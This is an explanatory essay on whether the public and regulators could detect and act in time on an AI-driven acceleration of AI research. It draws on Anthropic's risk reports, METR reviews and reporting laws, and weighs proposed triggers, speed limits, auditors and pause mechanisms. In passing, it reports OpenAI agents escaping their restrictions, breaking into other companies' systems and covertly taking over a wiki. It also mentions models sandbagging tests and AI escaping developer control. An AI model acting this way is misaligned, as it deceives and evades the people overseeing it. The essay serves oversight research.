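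Companies can also be late to disclose problems, as OpenAI was this year. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) recount in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that AI agents began to escape their restrictions inside OpenAI in May and were breaking into other companies' systems by July. OpenAI gave a partial account at the end of July, and more details emerged in August. OpenAI agents had also taken over an old German-language wiki to share notes on their tasks. Moody (2026) writes in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* that OpenAI seems to have known about this for months before it became public in September.

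Those incidents had victims outside the company, who could in principle have raised the alarm. A company could keep a doubling in the speed of its research secret for longer, because faster research has no such victims.

### Mythos Preview: a jump or a new trend?

Even a company that publishes its scores may not know whether its progress has accelerated. For example, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* compares Claude Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two months earlier, on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Mythos Preview scored about 161 and Opus 4.6 about 153. At the old rate, an 8-point gain would have taken six months.

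Anthropic estimated how much faster its scores were rising, but the answer depended on where it started the new trend.

| Start of the new trend | Points per year before | Points per year after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86x |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28x |

Nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7, which was back on the old trend. Mythos Preview could have been a one-off, perhaps because it was a larger model, as leaked information suggested it belonged to a new tier above Opus. Or it could have been the first sign of a faster trend that Opus 4.7 came too early to benefit from.

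A single model couldn't show whether Anthropic's progress had made a one-off jump or begun a lasting acceleration. At the old rate, Anthropic's score would have risen by 2.6 points in two months, so the jump put Mythos Preview about 5.4 points above the trend. A lasting increase in the rate to 28.8 points a year would take about five months to build up the same lead. Scores would clearly differ between the two cases only after that, and only someone who could see Anthropic's best models could tell them apart.

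Anthropic said that human researchers, not AI, had produced the gains it could identify, and that it had interviewed the people involved to confirm this. It called this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it could least support in public, because the details were sensitive. It gave outside reviewers more information. It also said it did not know whether the faster trend would continue.

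The evidence became clearer only in November, seven months later, when METR published results that included newer internal models. Mowshowitz points out that someone looking only at public models could still argue that nothing changed except for a single jump with Mythos, but that the internal models make this hard to believe. Much of the delay came from waiting for more models, so complete openness in April would not have removed it. If progress were much faster, new models might arrive sooner or be so much better that the change was obvious, but each month of waiting would also matter more.

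### The models of 15 July

A second case involves Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, which treats a doubling of the pace of AI progress as "dramatic acceleration". In a 186-page risk report published in August and covering February to July, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

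Anthropic was less sure in private. Brinsa reports that in the confidential version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Readers of the public version could learn that Anthropic thought it was below two, but not how close its estimate was.

METR saw both versions. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The public learned of this assessment 16 weeks after 15 July.

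The public also had to take much of METR's reasoning on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from the assessment of research speed that METR published the same day. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, list the kinds of evidence it had to leave out, and tell readers when a finding depended on that evidence. It also said that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to put it together.

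Anthropic has been more open about other risks. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that the company could have blocked or redacted the review but did neither. Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in a pilot study of AI agents used inside the companies, and METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* mentions almost no redactions that affected its conclusions.

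Companies have a harder time being open about research speed. The best evidence that a company has found a way to improve AI faster is often a description of the method, which its rivals want, so even a company that is sincere about safety might hide it. Publishing it could even make things worse by speeding up everyone else. Confidential review by outsiders is a reasonable compromise, but the public has to trust the reviewers, and it works only while companies let them in.

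### When the tests run out

Measuring AI's abilities gets harder as it improves, even for people with full access. Once a model passes nearly every task in a test, evaluators know only that its ability is at least as high as the test can measure. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* reports that Anthropic's tests reached this point in February, and that the company's judgement that the risk was very low then depended mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR concluded in May that the February report did not adequately support this judgement.

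A blog post on the next report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but was less confident because models had mastered its best tests.

Kinniment and colleagues also warn that research abilities are becoming harder to measure as they improve. One reason is that harder tests take longer to make. Someone has to do each task to establish how long it takes a person, so a test made of month-long tasks needs months of skilled work. Suppose evaluators build tasks eight times as long as the best models can now handle. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, models will catch up in about 11 months, or in a little over five if the doubling time halves. Stix and colleagues likewise warn that runaway progress could leave researchers too little time to replace tests that no longer work.

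These difficulties weaken the assumption that insiders would know. Anthropic's staff had far more information than the public this year but were still unsure whether their research had doubled in speed. According to the August report, the company also took eleven months to notice a gap in a safety filter. An intelligence explosion could begin without anyone inside or outside the companies being confident that it was happening. Staff would probably recognise a long one, since they would see their own work change.

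### What the law makes companies report

Most AI regulation applies when a company releases a product. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, examined how far American and European rules also cover internal deployment, the use of AI systems inside a company. As of January 2026, the most explicit rules on this were two state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

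| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential summary of risks from internal use | Every quarter | Every quarter |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Registration of large developers | None | Renewed every two years |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Only for staff who work on such risks | None |

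Both laws also require large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use. Developers must review those assessments before they use a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word. A developer could gradually expand its use of a model without deciding that the requirement applied. The missing definition is the first of three gaps that Kwon and Casper identify.

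Another gap is that internal systems can change continuously between reports. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a system in January and then retrains it and gives it new tools every day in February. By March the system may be much more capable, but if the company regards each change as minor, it need not disclose anything until its next quarterly summary.

The third gap is that regulators can't check what they receive. They get summaries rather than test results, and can't independently find out what systems a company runs. A proposed federal law would let officials demand code, training data and the models themselves. But they would first have to know which company to ask, and they would have no reason to suspect one that released nothing. By contrast, inspectors from the US nuclear regulator work inside power plants and can see monitoring data as it comes in.

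European rules are less clear about internal use. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) finds that the EU's AI Act could cover a system that a company puts into service for itself, unless the company built it only for scientific research. Testing and development before the system is put into service probably fall outside the Act. Kwon and Casper think the research exemption should not protect a company that uses AI to develop commercial models.

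The code of practice that adds detail to the EU's AI Act tells companies to report serious incidents throughout a model's life. But detailed reports on its capabilities are due only when the company puts it on the market. If a model stays inside the company, regulators mainly get a high-level description of the company's safety procedures.

An intelligence explosion might not trigger any of these requirements in time. Faster research is not in itself a safety incident, and the quarterly summaries cover catastrophic risk, not the pace of progress. A company that honestly considered the risk low could submit its summaries on time without revealing that its research had become five times faster.

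### Indicators that would show more

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 measures of how much AI research is automated and whether people can still oversee it. Seven are most relevant to what outsiders could learn.

| Indicator | What it could reveal | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Compute needed to reach a fixed test score | Faster software progress | Does not show whether AI or something else caused it |
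| How a company divides its compute among uses | More chips running AI researchers | Companies would need a system for classifying each use |
| Compute as a share of research spending | Machines replacing staff | Larger training runs also raise it |
| Number of researchers | Fewer people needed | May rise until automation is nearly complete |
| How researchers spend their time | A move from doing research to checking AI's work | Needs software that monitors employees |
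| AI's part in major decisions | AI choosing training runs or allocating chips | Subjective and commercially sensitive |
| Attempts by AI systems to subvert research | A growing need for oversight | Misses attempts that succeed in staying hidden |

Several of these measures would be misleading alone. For example, a company might hire more researchers because AI has made each of them more valuable, so a growing staff would not show that automation was far away. Chan and colleagues recommend looking at the measures together. If AI took part in more major decisions while people found more mistakes in its work, that would be more worrying than either change by itself.

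One proposal is for companies to report the most sensitive figures to governments in confidence, perhaps combined across the industry so that no company reveals its strategy. But combining the figures would also hide a sudden change at a single company, which is where an intelligence explosion would probably start. Outsiders could already estimate two of the indicators, the number of researchers and the use of compute, from public sources.

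Companies already publish some figures of this kind, such as OpenAI's on the compute that runs its coding models and Anthropic's on the code its engineers merge. These are useful, but each company chooses what to publish and when, and could stop if a figure became embarrassing or too helpful to competitors. If companies published on a fixed schedule, outsiders could also learn something when a figure was missing.

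### Why complete secrecy is unlikely

A secret project of the kind discussed in early debates would be very hard to run today. An intelligence explosion would need an enormous number of chips, and the data centres that house them are too large and use too much power to hide. Outsiders therefore have a good idea of which few companies could start one, but they can't see how a company divides its chips between customers and research. A large shift towards research might force the company to raise prices or limit use, but customers would have to guess the reason.

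Staff are a better source of information. On 28 July, 1,134 employees of AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, published an open letter asking for a way to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". More than 1,300 people have now signed it, according to MINT's *Regulation and Frontier Governance* (2026). In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and said that the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all". *'Gambling with our lives'* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) reports that a senior colleague publicly agreed. *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026) describes similar warnings from researchers at OpenAI.

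Mowshowitz was surprised that METR's findings surprised anyone, since people inside the companies had been saying much the same for months. Dario Amodei had argued in September that AI was increasingly building its own successors, and called on the industry to slow down. The companies also volunteer a good deal of information. In an earlier post, *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz admits that he had been wrong to be sceptical of such reports, because Anthropic was revealing new and sometimes alarming information that it did not have to disclose.

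People outside the companies can also watch revenue. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and at a rate of 8x a year in early 2026. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about 10x a year and OpenAI's 3x to 4x, so the combined rate rose as Anthropic became a larger part of the total. The rise therefore doesn't show that either company was growing faster. Revenue also doesn't reflect models that a company keeps for itself.

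These signs make it very unlikely that AI could take over AI research without the public hearing about it, and the public has already heard. The public is much less likely to know how fast progress is at a given moment, because warnings from staff rarely contain numbers and the numbers that companies release describe past progress. This delay matters more as progress speeds up. The table converts some of this year's delays, and two others, into years of progress at the old rate.

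| Delay | Progress missed at twice the old pace | Progress missed at ten times the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| Three months between quarterly summaries | 6 months | 2.5 years |
| 16 weeks from the July models to METR's verdict | 7 months | 3 years |
| Six months from GPT-4's first internal use to its release | 1 year | 5 years |
| Seven months from Mythos Preview to METR's estimate | 14 months | 6 years |

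If progress becomes ten times faster, as Aschenbrenner expects, outsiders who learn about a change half a year late will have missed the equivalent of five years of progress at today's rate. Staff could raise the alarm sooner, and probably would if they saw progress that fast. But automation may reduce the number of people who take part in the research, as Chan and colleagues point out, leaving fewer employees who know enough to give a warning.

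## Whether oversight bodies would have time to act

A warning from staff is useful only if someone can act on it in time. A regulator or legislature has to detect that AI progress has sped up, verify that the change is real, decide what to do, and then make companies comply. Recent cases show roughly how long each step can take.

### From detection to enforcement

METR's work at Anthropic covers the first two steps. The faster trend in Anthropic's scores began in October 2025, and METR's staff started their assessment ten months later, on 12 August 2026. The assessment took another eleven weeks. Some of the ten-month delay was unavoidable, because the trend became clear only as more models appeared.

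Deciding and enforcing can take far longer. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and EU governments gave their final approval in May 2024. OpenAI released ChatGPT during the negotiations, and lawmakers had to add rules for general-purpose models. Those rules have applied since August 2025, but the Act let the Commission enforce them only from August 2026. The main rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, were originally due to apply that month too. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027, more than six and a half years after it proposed the Act.

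Governments can act much faster in an emergency. In March 2020 the US Congress passed the CARES Act, a pandemic relief package worth about $2.2 trillion, eight days after its sponsors introduced the first version. The president signed it the same day, and the first payments reached people's bank accounts 15 days later.

| Step | Case | Time taken | Progress at twice the past rate | Progress at ten times the past rate |
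|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting | Start of Anthropic's faster trend to start of METR's assessment | 10 months | 1.7 years | 8 years |
| Verifying | METR's assessment | 11 weeks | 5 months | 2 years |
| Deciding | CARES Act, introduction to signature | 8 days | 16 days | 2.6 months |
| Deciding | EU AI Act, proposal to final approval | 37 months | 6 years | 31 years |
| Enforcing | CARES Act, signature to first payments | 15 days | 1 month | 5 months |
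| Enforcing | EU AI Act, final approval to the original date for high-risk rules | 26 months | 4.4 years | 22 years |

The largest figures are unrealistic, because progress would probably reach some limit first. But a law that took as long as the AI Act would come well after a tenfold explosion had ended.

In a favorable scenario for oversight, an assessment as quick as METR's and a law as quick as the CARES Act would together take about 100 days. Suppose the aim is to act before AI makes as much progress as it would in three years at the past rate. At twice that rate, this much progress takes 18 months, so the response would finish almost 15 months early. It would finish about four months early at five times the past rate and nine days early at ten times. Above about eleven times, it would be too late.

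Those figures assume that the assessment begins on the first day. If it began after a ten-month wait like the one at Anthropic, the response would come too late at any pace above about 2.7 times the past rate. The wait would probably be shorter in a tenfold speed-up, which would be much easier to notice than a doubling. Ordinary lawmaking is already too slow for AI at its present pace. Emergency action could succeed even in a fairly fast explosion if somebody were already monitoring progress inside the AI companies.

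### A century of change in a decade

Oversight bodies would have to deal with other technologies as well as AI, because AI that can do research would speed up their development. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) imagine that everything discovered between 1925 and 2025 had been discovered in the first ten years. Physicists would have discovered nuclear fission in mid-1926, and the first test of an atomic bomb would have followed about 200 days later. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that with only 24 hours to decide, they would probably have chosen a much riskier course.

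MacAskill and Moorhouse offer another version, in which technology changes as much as it really did over the century but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. This is a better comparison than one in which everything speeds up equally, including people's thoughts and conversations, because then the same history would simply happen faster. AI might produce discoveries ten times faster, but it would not speed up voters' learning or diplomats' trust-building to match, and elections would still happen on fixed dates.

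MacAskill and Moorhouse think a century of technological progress is likely to happen in under ten years. They estimate that human research effort grows by about 4% a year, while the research that AI systems could do grows about 25-fold a year. The second figure is the product of a tenfold yearly gain in the efficiency of running models and a 2.5-fold yearly growth in the chips available to run them. Once AI does about as much research as people do, total research effort would start growing at close to AI's rate.

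The tenfold gain rests partly on falling prices, which are a poor measure of efficiency. With the 3.2x a year from Tadepalli's main source, AI research effort would grow 8x a year instead of 25x, which is still far faster than 4%. The argument is weaker when it moves from research effort to new technology. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect mathematics and computer science to speed up most, and fields that need slow or expensive experiments, such as drug development, to speed up less. Software could therefore advance by a century in the time medicine advances by only a decade or two.

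They also argue that people cannot leave all the preparation to future AI. Some dangers will arrive before AI systems are capable and trustworthy enough to help. Some solutions are possible only in advance, such as an agreement to share power after highly advanced AI arrives. Governments and companies have a reason to accept such an agreement while any of them could end up behind. Once one is clearly ahead, it has much less reason to sign, however good its AI advisers are.

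The case for early work is weaker for some other proposals, such as starting now to design property law for resources in space. Better-informed people with AI help could probably do that later, and early drafts may rest on wrong guesses. Repairing slow institutions is more urgent, because a government that takes a year or more to buy software will not be able to use good AI advice when it needs it.

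### Why defences could fall behind

A short period of very fast progress would be less worrying if defences sped up as much as dangers. Chan and colleagues think this could happen in computer security, where both attackers and defenders work mostly with software. In biology, they expect defenders to fall behind. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus copies itself and spreads, whereas people have to manufacture, transport and administer vaccines.

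The order in which abilities arrive could make this worse. A model might become able to help design a dangerous virus before its developer has good safeguards against misuse. If those safeguards took six months to build, the developer would fall six months behind at the past rate of progress. If progress were ten times faster, the same six months would bring as much progress as five years did before.

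Chan and colleagues also worry that automation would make the people responsible for oversight worse at it. Researchers who no longer do the work have fewer chances to find mistakes, and may eventually lose the skill to recognise them. Companies could use AI systems to check other AI systems, but nobody yet knows how to do this reliably. A faulty system might then pass on its faults to its successors before anyone noticed.

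Fast progress could also make other governments act rashly. If one country seemed about to turn a small lead in military research into a decisive one, its rivals might threaten or attack it first. They would have to rely on incomplete information to judge how close it was to a decisive lead, and the measurement problems at Anthropic suggest they could easily be wrong.

### Reasons to expect more time

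Chan and colleagues note that even AI systems far better than people at everything would need time to run experiments, set up supply chains for unusual materials and comply with regulations. An intelligence explosion inside a data centre might therefore end years before it transformed factories or hospitals, which would give governments time to respond to most economic effects. This delay would help much less against threats that need little new equipment, such as hacking or an AI system that escapes its developer's control. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) fears that within 6 to 12 months a badly behaved group of AI agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

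AI might also become superhuman in a few fields long before it is superhuman in general. Chan and colleagues mention hacking and mathematics as likely examples, and say that this would give society more time. People would have warning and some experience with powerful but limited systems. How much this would help depends on which abilities come first. A system that excelled only at mathematics would give governments easy practice, while one that excelled only at hacking or AI research would make the problem arrive sooner.

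#### Faster institutions

Governments could use AI to respond faster. AI systems could read companies' reports as they arrive, test new models and draft rules. But Vaintrob (2025), in *The AI Adoption Gap*, found that the US government was falling behind private companies in adopting AI. Private job listings were four times as likely to involve AI as public ones, and the Department of Defense accounted for 70–90% of federal AI contracts. The civilian agencies that would oversee AI companies were among the slowest to adopt AI. Vaintrob blames a shortage of technical staff, complicated purchasing rules, old computer systems and the fact that officials stand to lose more if something new fails than they gain if it works.

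Most of these causes existed long before modern AI, so they are unlikely to disappear soon. As AI progress accelerates, the same delay leaves oversight bodies further behind.

Vaintrob considers it safer for agencies to adopt AI gradually than to wait, but doesn't conclude that they should adopt it as fast as possible. Agencies that wait too long may adopt AI in a rush during a crisis, when they have little time to test it and depend heavily on the companies that sell it, which are often the same companies they are supposed to regulate. Vaintrob also suggests preparing teams of AI experts who could join the government at short notice.

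Governments can become more capable without becoming better restrained. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* points out that officials and soldiers can refuse unlawful orders, as several South Korean commanders did during the constitutional crisis of 2024. AI systems that replaced them might obey such orders. If the executive and the military adopt AI much faster than courts and legislatures, the government as a whole would respond faster, but the judges and legislators meant to check it could not keep up. Forethought therefore recommends helping them use AI too.

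MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the speed of human thought and the timetables of institutions to limit how quickly decisions are made, however good AI advisers become. AI could plausibly cut an eleven-week assessment to a few weeks, but it could do much less to speed up a vote that depends on two parties reaching a compromise.

#### Companies and crises

The companies could give everyone more time by slowing down. They control the research, so they could act within days, without a new law. But competition discourages this. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a July open letter from AI company employees, describes intense pressure on every company and country not to slow down alone. A company that did so might lose customers and staff, and overall progress might hardly change if its rivals carried on.

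Congress passed the CARES Act in eight days, which shows that legislators can move quickly, but it was in some ways an easy case. The danger was visible to everyone, and Congress was mainly sending out money, often to bank accounts the tax authorities already had on file. A law restricting AI research would need officials who understood the research and some way to see what companies were doing, and Congress can't create those in eight days. The CARES Act also became law nine weeks after the first confirmed American case.

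The government's response to this year's AI incidents is a closer comparison. OpenAI partly described its agents' attacks on other companies at the end of July, and the White House announced an agreement with leading AI companies on 29 September. Two months is fairly quick by normal standards, but the agreement was voluntary, and if AI progress were ten times faster than in the past, two months would bring as much progress as 20 months did before.

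### Measures that could work at short notice

If waiting until an explosion is underway would leave too little time to respond, governments and companies can do some of the work beforehand. Chan and colleagues recommend preparing measures in advance and activating them as evidence appears. Each proposal could save time at some point between detection and enforcement, but all have drawbacks, and several could be abused.

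#### Triggers agreed in advance

A trigger is a rule that requires a particular action when a measurement passes a threshold. For example, a company might agree to stop expanding its automated research if its rate of progress doubles. People would then argue about whether a doubling is dangerous before anyone had a commercial interest in the answer.

Neither Anthropic nor METR could be sure whether Anthropic's models had crossed the company's own threshold by July, which shows how such a rule can fail. Brinsa reports that METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two". When reasonable methods give such different answers, a company could argue for months about whether it had reached two.

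A better rule would say who has to prove what. For example, the company might have to act once the 95% interval includes a speed-up of two, unless it can show that the true figure is lower. METR's interval for Anthropic's scores ran from 1.5 to 2.8, so this rule would have applied. But the rule would cause more false alarms. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3, and in that case Anthropic would have slowed useful research for little reason. Companies would also have an incentive to choose measurements that look reassuring.

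#### Speed limits

Chan and colleagues suggest that policymakers consider limiting how much AI capabilities can increase within a given period. Unlike a one-off trigger, this limit would keep applying for as long as progress would otherwise exceed it. Regulators could set it at a pace that testing and safety research can match.

A speed limit might allow a company to gain no more than 1.5 points a month on an index like Anthropic's, slightly above the old pace of about 1.25 and well below the recent 2.4. But new models arrive in jumps. The 8-point jump to Claude Mythos Preview would have used up more than five months of the allowance, so the company would have had to hold the model back or train a weaker one. Averaging the limit over a year would solve this problem, but it would also allow a very large jump all at once, which a speed limit is partly meant to prevent.

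A limit on test scores would miss abilities that the tests don't cover. A company could delay its tests, or a model might perform worse on purpose. Limits on computing power are easier to check, but they would not stop a software explosion.

Slower AI progress could also delay cures. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. If AI speeds up medicine as much as Amodei hopes, every year of delay would mean deaths that faster progress could have prevented. Limiting the speed of AI research while leaving existing models mostly unrestricted in medicine would prevent some of those deaths, but not all.

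#### Auditors inside companies

Permanent outside auditors could speed up both detection and verification. METR's staff had to learn how Anthropic worked before they could judge its research speed. Auditors who were already there could update their estimate whenever a new model finished training. Amodei proposes giving outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, so that they can report incidents and examine training as well as finished models. There is a precedent in banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee.

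Anthropic committed to this in September and has since begun working with such evaluators. Chan and colleagues think governments could require it of certain companies, or require outside tests before a company uses a new system internally. Those tests matter more here than tests before release.

The auditors would learn secrets that rivals and foreign governments want, so every extra person with access is a security risk. They might also become too friendly with the company staff they see daily, or hope for a job there. Few people are qualified to do the work. METR's assessment used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for one company, and continuous work at half a dozen companies would need many more. Auditors also can't stop anything themselves, so unless they can report what they find to someone with the power to act, they would save eleven weeks but still have to wait for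 a legislature to respond.

#### Pausing research without switching everything off

Enforcement would be quicker if governments had an option between doing nothing and shutting down a whole data centre. Chan and colleagues suggest that AI companies and data-centre operators develop ways to pause specific research workloads. Automated researchers could then stop while hospitals and businesses kept using existing models.

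Someone would have to tell research apart from ordinary customer use, and a company could disguise its research. Auditors inside the company could make that harder. An emergency switch would be a tempting target for hackers, and a mistaken pause could waste weeks of expensive training.

The greatest danger is political abuse. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could use a badly designed pause mechanism to slow every company except one it favoured. That company might then gain such a lead that lifting the pause would not restore competition. A safer rule would apply to all leading companies and expire after 30 days unless a court or legislature renewed it. But judges or legislators would then have only 30 days to make another difficult decision.

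#### Checking what other countries do

A national limit on the speed of AI development is hard to defend if another country can ignore it. Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare ways of verifying an international agreement before they need one. Countries could also report incidents and warning signs to each other and rehearse their responses in war games. These smaller steps require much less trust than a treaty and would make a sudden attack based on a misunderstanding less likely.

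Full verification is much harder. Inspectors would need to know what large groups of chips were doing without learning the methods that make a company's models valuable. Inspections would have to be strict enough to keep countries that cheated from getting ahead of those that obeyed, but governments would refuse inspections that were too intrusive, perhaps with good reason. Verification also takes the longest to build, so it is the measure least likely to be ready if people wait for clear evidence of an explosion.

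### What governments had adopted by late 2026

Apart from the reporting laws in California, New York and the EU, governments had adopted little that would limit the pace of AI research. According to Forethought, a US executive order gives at least some parts of the government access to frontier models for up to 30 days before companies release them to other trusted partners. This could reveal dangerous abilities before a model spreads. But the government gets access only when a company plans a release, which may be long after the company has started using the model for its own research. If AI were progressing at ten times its past rate, it would make ten months of progress in those 30 days.

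Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement of 29 September. It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, and refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. President Trump described it as "morally binding" and praised the companies for policing themselves. The accord could speed up verification if companies follow it, but it gives nobody the power to enforce it.

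The accord followed a month of public argument about slowing down. In his September essay, Amodei proposed that companies admit outside evaluators, and that companies in democracies then agree on safety standards and limits to unchecked progress. He also proposed that democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He committed Anthropic only to admitting evaluators. Some coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

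Amodei had not supported earlier calls for a pause. He thinks the models of 2023 were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of advanced AI, and compares studying them to learning about human psychology from bacteria. He argues that current models are good enough to make the time useful, and that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. If those abilities are two years away at the old pace of progress, they are one year away at today's doubled pace, so returning to the old pace would gain a year.

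Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, responded favourably when Anthropic's chief executive proposed slowing the commercial race. Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, reports that other leaders objected to the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety on their own. Karpf agrees that the race is dangerous but doubts that the companies should regulate themselves. He notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive made the proposal.

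That conflict of interest is real, but it doesn't make Amodei's argument wrong. Anthropic has also given outsiders more access than the law requires. But METR's assessment, which ended more than six weeks after the essay appeared, still found the doubled pace. Research already under way may explain that, and Amodei never promised to slow down alone. The finding nevertheless suggests that calls for restraint, even from the head of a company, are a poor substitute for a rule that applies to everyone.

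The White House has taken steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei (2026) welcomes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. A hotline could help a government learn sooner about an accident abroad, but neither country would learn how fast the other's research was moving unless they also agreed to share that information.

Amodei's November essay also outlines a possible American law. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, set speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and control the pace of the most advanced development more generally. He considers a complete stop impossible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might continue. The outline is at the start of a process that took the EU more than three years, and Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that Congress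 can also take several years to act. Even if Congress passed such a law within twelve months, AI would have made two years of progress by then at Anthropic's present pace.
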